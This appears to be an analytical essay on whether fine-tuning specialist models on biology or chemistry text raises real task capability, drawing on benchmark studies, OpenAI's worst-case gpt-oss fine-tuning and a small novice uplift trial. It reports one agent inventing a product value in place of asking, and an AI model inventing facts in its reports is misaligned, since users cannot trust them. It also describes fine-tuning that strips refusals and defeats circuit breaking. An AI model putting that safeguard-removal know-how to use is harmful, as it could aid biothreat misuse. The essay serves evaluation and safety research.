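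The amount of text needed to teach a model a subject depends on the model's earlier training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of one-billion-parameter models and also trained some of them to predict it badly. They measured how much fine-tuning each kind needed before it could predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The models trained to predict medical text badly needed more than 20 times as many tokens as those trained only on filtered data. The amount of fine-tuning therefore means little unless we also know how the original model was trained.

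All the *Deep Ignorance* scores come from multiple-choice questions or their fill-in versions. The models had no instruction training to turn them into assistants, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning made them better at correcting a protocol, using tools or helping a person. Their runs show how difficult it can be to raise S in a model that lacks it, but not how a higher S would affect task success.

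### Reciting a fact and using it

A model may learn a fact from fine-tuning and still fail to use it. Suppose the guild's specialist can correctly state that a certain yeast stops working below eight degrees, but proposes fermenting with that yeast at five when asked for a winter recipe. It would get full marks for the fact on the quiz, even though beer made from its recipe would fail.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) offers some direct evidence of such gaps. It tested a language model on the same facts in six forms throughout its original training, including finishing a sentence, answering an open question and judging whether a statement was true. The model became competent at sentence completion after about 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at a negated form of the multiple-choice questions after 868,000.

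Individual facts did not carry over reliably from one form to another either. The researchers took facts the model could already retrieve in one form and checked whether it could retrieve each of them in another form by the expected step.

| Form of question | Facts that appeared by the expected step |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 72% |
| Judging a statement | 65% |
| Open question | 50% |
| Filling in a blank | 47% |
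| Negated multiple choice | 42% |
| Completing a sentence | 32% |

Known facts were more likely to appear in ordinary multiple choice than in any of the other five forms. A model that picks the right option may therefore be unable to produce the same fact in a written answer, which is what a person following its advice would need. However, these were single facts that the model learned in its original training, and the pattern may differ for facts added later.

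Research is mixed on whether models can apply fine-tuned facts beyond their training examples. Casper and colleagues review attempts to implant false beliefs about hazardous procedures as a safeguard, and report that such beliefs often generalise poorly. Changing one belief also affects related ones in ways that are hard to control. If true facts added by fine-tuning behave similarly, a specialist model could answer the questions it had trained for but struggle with problems that required the same facts in a different form. But the review also cites work on out-of-context reasoning, in which models infer general knowledge from pieces of information in their training data, so a specialist model capable of this could learn more than its training texts state explicitly.

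The kind of fine-tuning probably matters. Some security models receive reinforcement learning on tasks, which rewards knowing a fact only when the model uses it successfully. The coefficient on S may be larger for those models, and their general ability may also improve.

### When knowledge is the limit

Some models fail because they lack knowledge. A capable model might have a G of 0.8 but an S of only 0.1, perhaps because its developer filtered the training data. It would score 64 on the quiz and, if the scarcer of G and S limits success, complete 6.5% of the tasks. Fine-tuning that raises S to 0.8 would bring the quiz score to 78 and task success to 52%. The small specialist's quiz score also rose by 14 points, but its task success did not change under the same assumption.

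The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models come close to this case, though only in answering questions. They could generally understand the material and lacked only the facts, so they answered well once they had the right passage to read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstract.

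This setting favours knowledge, because the team asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract in hand. Growing a virus or breaking into a network is seldom trivial, even for someone who has read the relevant text. The result is still a reason not to dismiss every specialist model as one that has only learned to score better on tests. If a strong general model has a gap in one field, filling it could matter a great deal.

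A search tool can also supply a fact the model lacks, but O'Brien and colleagues note that people could search for it themselves, so the model would probably offer them limited uplift. Fine-tuning should add most when the knowledge is hard to find or scattered across many sources, but such material is also hard to collect for training. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data may be the main obstacle, since even the fairly harmless WMDP collection was expensive to make. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into building a truly hazardous dataset relates to the results of training on it.

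A specialist model might also be better at searching. Human experts search for answers in their own field more effectively than other people do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this by giving search tools and complex real-world tasks to two large models, one with knowledge of the field and one without. If the two models had equal general ability, the experiment would measure how much exposure to a field helps in practice.

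## Why correct answers may not add up to a finished task

A quiz marks each answer separately, so a model that gets 85 of 100 questions right scores 85%. In a practical task, getting most of the steps right may not produce a usable result. A brewer who does nine things correctly and then ferments the beer in a dirty tank ends up with undrinkable beer.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a task has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and that one failure ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then

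P = pⁿ

Under this formula, a ten-step task has about a 20% chance of success when p = 0.85 and about a 60% chance when p = 0.95, so raising each step's success rate by ten percentage points triples the success rate for the whole task. Failure becomes more likely than success when a task has more than 4 steps at p = 0.85, 13 at 0.95 or 68 at 0.99.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that small gains on short tests can mean large gains in the length of task a model can complete. For example, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% on every step would allow tasks five times as long. A specialist model's last few quiz points would therefore be important if they carried over to every step, but fine-tuning on texts mainly helps with the steps that depend on those texts.

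### Noticing and repairing errors

The formula assumes that nobody ever corrects a mistake. Let d be the probability of noticing a failed step in time, and allow one more attempt with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × d × p

If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 85% of the time, someone who never notices a failure finishes the task 20% of the time. Someone who notices half of the failures and retries each of those steps once finishes 41% of the time, and someone who notices nine in ten finishes 70% of the time. Without any checking, each step would have to succeed 96.5% of the time to reach 70%. Some mistakes, such as an infected batch of beer, can't be undone.

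Repeating a step and comparing the answers also helps when errors are random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small general model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time, drawing answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The system made no errors. If the right answer has a single wrong rival and needs a lead of k votes, a step succeeds with probability

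1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.85 and k = 3, each step would succeed 99.5% of the time, and a ten-step task would succeed 95% of the time. But the method needs answers that a program can compare and a model that is right more often than wrong on every step.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle that does not meet the second condition. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of pieces swap places on a line. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, where adding votes only reinforced the wrong move. With 13 pieces on each side, it never finished the puzzle by voting. When Pushkin and Abbé had it look eight moves ahead at difficult points and combined the overlapping predictions, it finished 76% of the time. A model that lacks a fact will probably also give similar wrong answers each time, so voting does little to make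 up for missing knowledge.

### Why the steps are not independent

Multiplying success rates also leaves out differences between the people or models making the attempts. Suppose half of a group of brewers succeed at each step 95% of the time and the other half 75%. The average is still 85%, but 33% of all attempts at the ten-step task succeed instead of 20%, and the better half produces most of the successes.

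Mistakes that cause further mistakes make an agent less likely to finish a task. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a chain of software bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures in the main setting (318 of 663) involved bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, also cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages.

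Success rates alone are not enough to determine which effect dominates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. This model fitted data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reasonably well. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that such data cannot establish this, because averaging over easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same tasks gave some evidence against a falling risk for five leading models, but that evidence rests on assumptions that could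 not be checked with the data.

Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying the success rates of the individual steps to get a baseline, then investigating any gap between that baseline and the real success rate. The example below uses the product as this kind of baseline.

### Twelve steps, three of which depend on knowledge

Suppose brewing a difficult beer takes twelve steps. Three depend on knowledge of yeast that the guild's specialist has learned, and the success rate for each of these rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The rate for each of the other nine, such as keeping equipment clean and noticing that fermentation has stalled, stays at 0.7.

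Before fine-tuning: 0.6³ × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.9%

After fine-tuning: 0.9³ × 0.7⁹ ≈ 2.9%

Success is more than three times as likely, but 97 of every 100 attempts still fail. Among a thousand brewers, about 21 more would succeed with the specialist model. The tripling would matter a great deal if the product were a weapon and many people were trying to make it, but the 97% failure rate is more informative about what one beginner could do.

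The table shows that the value of knowledge about yeast depends on the other nine steps. Even perfect knowledge of yeast would raise the chance of completing the task to only 4%, because those steps must also succeed. Raising the chance of success at each of the nine from 0.7 to 0.8 would achieve the same 2.9% overall as the fine-tuning did, without any new knowledge.

| Success on each of the other nine steps | Knowledge steps at 0.6 | Knowledge steps at 0.9 | Difference |
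|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 2 points |
| 0.80 | 2.9% | 9.8% | 7 points |
| 0.90 | 8.4% | 28.2% | 20 points |
| 0.95 | 13.6% | 45.9% | 32 points |

A quiz on the yeast questions would show the same 30-point gain in every row, and the ratio is about 3.4 in each, but the number of additional successes varies more than fifteenfold across the rows.

### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out many steps when they already have all the knowledge they need. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the facts and the plan, so only the model and the length of the task varied. The main comparison used general open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a range that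 covers the usual size of a specialist model.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having every total correct so far. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, although the smaller ones had the same information. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when each was tested separately, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total.

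Compounding was only part of the explanation, because accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues put false totals into the record of earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the more new errors models made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. Training models to reason in writing before answering prevented this effect in Qwen3, whose reasoning versions were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the record.

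Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one reply. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, completed only a few additions when it had to answer directly. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy. Fine-tuning a small model on biology texts would not obviously have the same effect.

Later work on small models suggests that different parts of a task fail for different reasons. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 simple records in a row without written reasoning. The model kept count without error in 8,000 steps, but its error rate in recognising records it had already seen rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval raised one count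 by ten, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected it within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

Some open-weight models can complete much longer sequences with suitable software around them. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b to compute a checksum through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the last. With one provider, the model was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%). The formula predicts 14% if each step is 99% reliable. Another 71 sessions, some aborted during development, never produced an answer. Success depended on the software returning the model's earlier reasoning in the separate channel where the model had written it, and collapsed when the software removed that reasoning. Moving the reasoning into the model's visible replies did not help,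 and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

Long tasks remain difficult for the strongest general models as well. *ExeWorldBench* tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds. In its 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both running in Anthropic's coding tool, scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's own coding tool, so the supporting software mattered here too.

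### Asking, checking and using tools

Practical work requires deciding what to ask, which a quiz does not test. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In one case, the instructions asked for a product detail that the website did not have, and the agent invented a plausible value when it should have asked for clarification. This example does not show how common such failures are, but across the runs, planning and memory errors became dominant as tasks grew longer. These were strong general models, so knowing more facts is unlikely to make a small specialist model do better.

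In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice a wrong result by giving six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families multi-step tasks and introducing one fault into the tools they used. The agents reacted to 91.3% of faults that came with an error message, but to only 58.8% of wrong results that looked normal. The 58.8% figure overstates their ability to detect such faults, because they also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when the tool call had worked. Telling agents to check every result made no difference in the one pair of models given that instruction.

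In a laboratory or brewery, a failed step rarely comes with an error message. Cloudy beer may be infected, or it may only need another week. In the repair formula, d stands for the ability to tell the difference, and reasoning training did not improve it in Kraishan's study. Reasoning models' rate of noticing faults was 9.3 percentage points lower than that of their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often, but there was no clear difference in how often they recovered. According to research cited in *ReflectPO* (2026), agents are also worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones.

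Using tools requires further skills, such as recovering when a tool fails. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs reached the same end state 63.3% of the time, but when a tool the agent needed was removed, its run matched a fault-free one only 39.9% of the time. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested more than ten models on locating and repairing tool errors and found that even the best struggled when errors spread over several turns. OpenAI also saw general agent failures in security tests of gpt-oss.

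Developers can train models in some of these skills. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a project that trained agents on failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from about 24% to 90%. In an example from *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), the small Qwen3-8B model lost track of its environment after an error, while a version trained to recover used a search tool to check before continuing. Reinforcement learning on tasks could therefore improve several of the nine other steps at once.

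### Skills lost through narrow training

Fine-tuning can also make the other steps worse. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared specialist models with their parent models and found that general ability scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points. One specialist, a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on nutrition, was supposed to acknowledge when a query was not about food. The parent model did so 99.6% of the time, while the specialist did so 10.7% of the time.

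The loss matters most when a task needs old and new skills together. The same study used mathematics problems with extra conditions, such as answering only in lowercase letters. Fine-tuning improved the specialised skill, but the score for following the conditions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. A beginner who asks for a short list of what to check next needs the model to follow that instruction and know the subject.

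In the twelve-step example, suppose that fine-tuning raises the chance of success on each of the three knowledge steps to 0.9 but lowers it on each of the other nine from 0.7 to 0.6. The chance of finishing the task then falls from 0.9% to 0.7%, even though the fine-tuned model would do far better on the yeast quiz.

Such large losses are not inevitable. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found little to moderate forgetting when developers kept training models on large collections of text from one field, although the models then followed instructions less closely. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a way to restore general abilities after fine-tuning while keeping the specialised ones. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) concludes that the training method alone does not predict how much a model will forget, so developers have to measure it.

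### Help from people, search engines and stronger models

A specialist model used with other help only has to answer the questions that the user and other tools can't. The user can handle the equipment and notice a bad smell, a search engine can find a missing detail, and a stronger general model can plan the work and check the results.

This is a serious reason not to dismiss a specialist just because it fails long tasks by itself. If outside help raises the success rate on each of the nine other steps from 0.7 to 0.9, the specialist's knowledge raises overall success from 8.4% to 28.2%, a gain of 20 percentage points instead of 2. The experiments also show that outside help can be effective. Meyerson and colleagues' small model completed a million moves because people supplied the plan and software counted the votes, and a one-line reminder corrected the count in Serval's runs. *Adversaries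 Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that weaker models working with a stronger one succeeded more often at harmful tasks than either did alone.

However, the argument depends on the helper having the skills the model lacks. Serval's reminder came from a program that had the true count, whereas a beginner often doesn't know which step has gone wrong. In a laboratory trial, beginners dropped out at one step after another. An experienced brewer could make good use of a specialist model with extensive knowledge of yeast and poor planning skills, but a beginner might follow its wrong answers as readily as its right ones.

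A stronger general model may also know most of what the specialist knows. If it can raise the chance of success to 0.9 on all twelve steps, including the three knowledge steps, the user has a 28% chance of finishing the task without the specialist, which then adds nothing. The specialist adds most when the general model is capable but lacks the particular knowledge or will not provide it. Testing this requires comparing people who have only the stronger model with people who have both.

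## Biology and chemistry: from questions to protocols and design tasks

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI carried out worst-case fine-tuning on two copies of the model, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. It released neither copy. OpenAI and outside testers then gave the biology copy question tests, protocol tests and design tasks. The results varied considerably by type of test.

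### The adversary and the training

OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could collect specialist data and do a great deal of further training, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Few groups fit that description. OpenAI also used its own best training methods, so the results should be closer to an upper limit than to what a hobbyist would get.

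OpenAI trained the model to comply with requests that the released version refuses. For the reinforcement learning with a web browser, it took tasks from public question sets and from private collections, one of them made with biosecurity specialists. The public sets included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Because the model trained on these sets, evidence of its abilities has to come from other tests.

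In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI therefore added a training set of protocols with deliberate mistakes for the model to find. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, had urged OpenAI to train on material closer to its protocol test.

### Above the experts on questions, below them on protocols

OpenAI used two tests of protocol debugging. The first was ProtocolQA, a published test from which OpenAI had removed the answer options. Each question contains a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added and a description of the failed result, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI built the second test, TroubleshootingBench, for this study, using procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not available online. Its errors concern tacit knowledge, which people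 usually learn by doing the work and seldom write down.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes most of the expert baselines. An 80th-percentile expert did better than about four fifths of the experts tested.

| Test | Form of answer | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Written, marked against a rubric | About 20% | Above |
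| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (most common expert answer) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Written | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The fine-tuned model beat most experts at choosing the right answer to questions about practical know-how. It did worse than the median expert at finding a fault in a published procedure and explaining how to fix it, despite training on similar material. OpenAI checked that the model never refused a ProtocolQA question, so refusals do not explain the low score. The answer format may explain part of the gap, since the tacit-knowledge test offers four options per question and the protocol tests offer none.

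OpenAI also compared the specialist with o3, its leading closed reasoning model at the time. The company had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The specialist scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on the other three tests.

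On average, the specialist did about as well as o3 across four of SecureBio's question tests. SecureBio also ran a wider assessment that added long-form biological design, design tasks for agents and manual red-teaming. In that assessment, the specialist generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model not fine-tuned for the comparison, but fell short of o3 in overall reliability and depth. The model card gives only this general verdict, without scores for the design tasks. The result is consistent with the view that specialist training helps more with questions than with long tasks, but it is too vague to show how much more.

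### Where the gains came from

OpenAI attributes most of the biology model's improvement to its new willingness to comply and to the browsing tool. The clearest example is the long questions about biological threats. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline. Much of the knowledge may have been in the model before fine-tuning, so the difference between the two scores could overstate how much it learned.

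The earlier invented example included general ability G and exposure S, but not willingness to answer. A model that refuses to answer scores badly whatever its G and S, and its score can rise dramatically when it stops refusing, even if neither changes. To find out how much a small specialist model learned from fine-tuning, an evaluator would have to separate wrong answers from refusals before and after. Stopping refusals can still make a model more dangerous, but how much more then depends on what the original model already knew.

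Browsing makes the model more capable, though a person with a search engine has some of the same help. Compliance and browsing account for most of the gain, so little of it comes from the biology material itself. Asking several copies of the model the same multiple-choice question and taking the most common answer did not raise the score, as one would expect if the copies had the same gaps in knowledge.

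OpenAI infers from a side experiment that an adversary might gain little by simply adding more biology text. It had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in gpt-oss's original training data, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. After the same compliance training, the two models performed about equally well on biology. But halving the material on a subject is much milder than removing it, and removal left the *Deep Ignorance* models scoring close to chance on the fill-in questions. OpenAI itself says that further training on the filtered documents might have produced a more capable specialist model.

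Much of the specialist's lead over other open models also came from the original model. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was significantly better than its open-weight rivals both before and after the biology training. The specialist's margins were small on the other tests. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three rivals on the long questions. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were general models released while OpenAI was still testing. The model card describes both as competitive with the specialist on biosecurity tests, although they had no biology fine-tuning and no browser.

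### What the expert baselines can support

ProtocolQA was unusually important in the decision to release gpt-oss. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA score therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would classify it as High.

METR was concerned that OpenAI had used an earlier version of the test that overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI told METR that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them. One of the outside reviewers had recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test in the set measured error detection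 in the same way. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, but says this did not change its conclusions.

The baselines also come from few people. Nineteen scientists took ProtocolQA and twelve took TroubleshootingBench, all with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. Comparisons between models and experts depend heavily on these baselines, as results from a newer closed model show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench. The two scores differ by less than five points, but the first is below the 80th-percentile expert and the second is well above. The expert baseline is almost 18 points lower on TroubleshootingBench because the experts found its unpublished procedures much harder.

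In 2025, the gpt-oss specialist was below expert level at protocols on both tests, but the best closed models have since reached expert level on one of them. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry even though it still scores below the 54% line on ProtocolQA.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested nine models on realistic tasks involving laboratory procedures. The models were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse at tasks that called for an expert's sense of the most likely cause or the best approach. The paper bases this comparison on an informal reading of failed answers, so it is a tentative observation rather than a measurement. If it is right, models would have trouble learning this kind of judgement from texts, because experts seldom write it down.

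### The limits of the gpt-oss experiment

OpenAI lists several reasons why its specialist model may have fallen short of the real worst case. The training dataset was small and covered the necessary skills only partly. The software around the model was simple, and a setup with several agents or specialised tools might have done better. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that matter in an attack, and some margins of error were several percentage points wide.

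Another weakness of the comparison with other open models is that OpenAI fine-tuned only its own. The study therefore underestimates what an adversary could do with the others, and may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available. It also warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could eventually raise that capability to a dangerous level.

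OpenAI assumed that the adversary would start from gpt-oss itself. METR points to a case this assumption leaves out, in which a biotechnology company retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publishes the weights, and the adversary starts from that specialized model.

The 120-billion-parameter model is also fifteen times the size of the eight-billion-parameter models that people commonly turn into specialists, and it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released a 20-billion-parameter version at the same time but concentrated the study on the larger one. A smaller model might gain more from biology training because it starts with less knowledge, but it might also do less with what it gains because its general ability is lower. OpenAI's experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

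Meta tested its mid-sized, 32-billion-parameter Code World Model without any malicious fine-tuning. The table compares the earlier WMDP biology scores of this model and three larger open models with their BioLP-Bench scores, in percent.

| Model | WMDP biology | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 15.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 12.5 |
| Code World Model (32B) | 78.1 | 17.7 |

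None of the four models found more than a quarter of the mistakes, although each answered at least 78% of the knowledge questions correctly. The smallest model had the lowest WMDP score and the second-highest BioLP-Bench score. The rank correlation between the two scores is zero, but with four models this means only that WMDP scores did not predict how these four ranked on BioLP-Bench. The margins of error on BioLP-Bench are about three points, so the middle positions could easily change.

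The answer format probably matters here too. A private Meta test uses multiple-choice questions about missing or incorrect steps in protocols for low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. Scores ranged from 43.6% to 51.0%, and Qwen3-Coder scored highest, although it came last on BioLP-Bench. A developer checking whether a specialist could debug a protocol would get a different answer depending on whether the test supplied options.

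### One general model on several kinds of test

In November 2026 Reflection published results for its open-weight model Beam and 12 other open models. Beam is a large general-purpose model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of which are active at a time. The results are useful here because Reflection tested all 13 models on both questions and agent tasks.

One of those tasks was DNA fragment design. An agent receives a long DNA sequence and must plan shorter pieces that a laboratory could use to rebuild it. This is routine work in ordinary biology. A program checks the plan and gives no partial credit. Reflection also reports results on a second design task, which a jury of three other models graded.

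| Test | Beam | Beam's rank | Best model | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT (dangerous human pathogens) | 61% | 1st | 61% (Beam) | 31% |
| VCT (virology, text only) | 52% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| World-Class Biology (written answers) | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| DNA fragment design | 82.1% | 11th | 100% (three models) | – |
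| Second design task | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% (Kimi K3) | – |

Beam had the group's highest score on HPCT, which measures knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but came eleventh out of 13 on both design tasks. A specialist model's lead on a similar pathogen quiz would therefore be weak evidence that it could do the design work.

The contrast is less solid than the ranks suggest. HPCT has 100 questions, and the top five models are within one percentage point of one another, so any of them could have come first. Fragment design has ten sequences, and each model tried every sequence three times. Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts that Reflection scored. If those attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 92%, but it should be wider because attempts at the same sequence are related. One of the five failures was a refusal, which is not a measure of skill. But Reflection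 also left out two attempts that ran out of time after repeated tool-use errors, and counting them as failures would lower the score to 77%.

The fragment task was also too easy to separate the models well. Eleven of the 13, including Beam, solved all ten sequences at least once in three tries. A user with a program that recognises a correct design can simply try again, so the difference between 82% and 100% amounts to a little extra time. On the second design task, Beam averaged 27.9%. Counting only its best attempt at each of the ten sequences raises its score to 51.6% and its rank to fifth, but a user would have to know which attempt was best to benefit from that, and a beginner usually would not.

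Other models did well on both questions and design. GLM-5.2 led on VCT, came second on HPCT and passed every fragment design attempt. Inkling 1T, second on VCT, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one point behind Beam on HPCT, also had perfect design scores. Beam's rank on the question tests ranged from first on dangerous pathogens to eighth on molecular biology. Part of the apparent gap between knowledge and practical ability may therefore be a difference between subjects, since designing DNA fragments probably has more to do with molecular biology than with handling pathogens.

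In this group, knowledge of pathogens did not guarantee a high rank in design, but good models were often good at both, as one would expect of general models that share a common factor. Beam's results do not show how fine-tuning on pathogens would affect design skill, because nobody fine-tuned it that way and measured its design skill before and after.

Stronger closed models show a similar pattern, which is just as hard to interpret. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and found larger gains on questions than on agentic work. The model's best score on World-Class Biology was about nine points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On a test of reproducing biological AI models from scientific papers, the score rose three points, from 82% to 85%. A model that already succeeds 82% of the time has less room to improve, so the smaller gain need not mean slower progress. OpenAI's own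 three tests of biological prediction and design were harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained below the company's provisional threshold on each.

SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including experienced laboratory scientists with little computing background. These scientists already have the manual skills and would need help mainly with design and analysis.

### Twenty people with a model and no laboratory

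Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, with no other sources. An outside specialist marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody carried out any laboratory work.

The Kimi K3 group had a mean score of 6.6 and the Beam group a mean of 0.4, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. If the two models had been equally useful, chance would have decided which group this person joined, and that group would have had the higher mean however the other people were divided. The difference in means is therefore very weak evidence that Kimi K3 helps more.

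Even a real difference could have had causes other than ability, such as refusals. On SecureBio's refusal test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. A participant whose model refuses to help will write a poor plan, however much the model knows. The two models had almost identical scores on HPCT and VCT, with Beam slightly ahead on both.

Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The medians support this for a typical participant, but the trial had no group working with the internet alone, so it cannot measure uplift over ordinary sources. The trial was also too small to estimate well how often a novice would do exceptionally well, which matters for assessing misuse. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Larger trials, including some in real laboratories,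 give better estimates.

### Chemistry: mostly questions

Public evidence on chemical weapons relies more heavily on quizzes than the evidence on biological weapons does. OpenAI's gpt-oss study covered a category called "Biological and Chemical", and the training included chemistry questions, but all the tests it reported were about biology. Meta used WMDP's chemistry section and otherwise concentrated on biological agents. Reflection used the same section, along with refusal tests and an outside assessment.

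In Reflection's chemistry results, Beam scored 62.4%, towards the lower end of the 13 models, while GLM-5.3 led with 78.2%. Reflection cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability, and that the test does not measure whether a model would help someone in conversation. WMDP's developers gave much the same cautions about the whole test.

Those qualifications also limit what a low score can show. Reflection cites Beam's result as evidence that the model's chemical knowledge is at the level of public science. A modest score suggests that Beam has no unusual store of chemical knowledge, but it doesn't show what Beam could do with a search engine or after fine-tuning on chemistry texts.

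Harmless chemistry offers more direct evidence on specialists of the usual size. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecular structure, compares ten chemistry specialists, most with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, with the general models they were built from. Eight scored lower than the originals. One specialist based on Llama 3 8B scored 1.9%, against 4.7% for the original. The clearest exception was ChemDFM-R-14B, which scored 8.6%, up from 6.5%. The specialists may well know more about other aspects of chemistry, but their training seldom improved this kind of reasoning and often seems to have made it worse. However, every score was below 9%, so the test was extremely hard for all the models and might miss improvements on easier problems.

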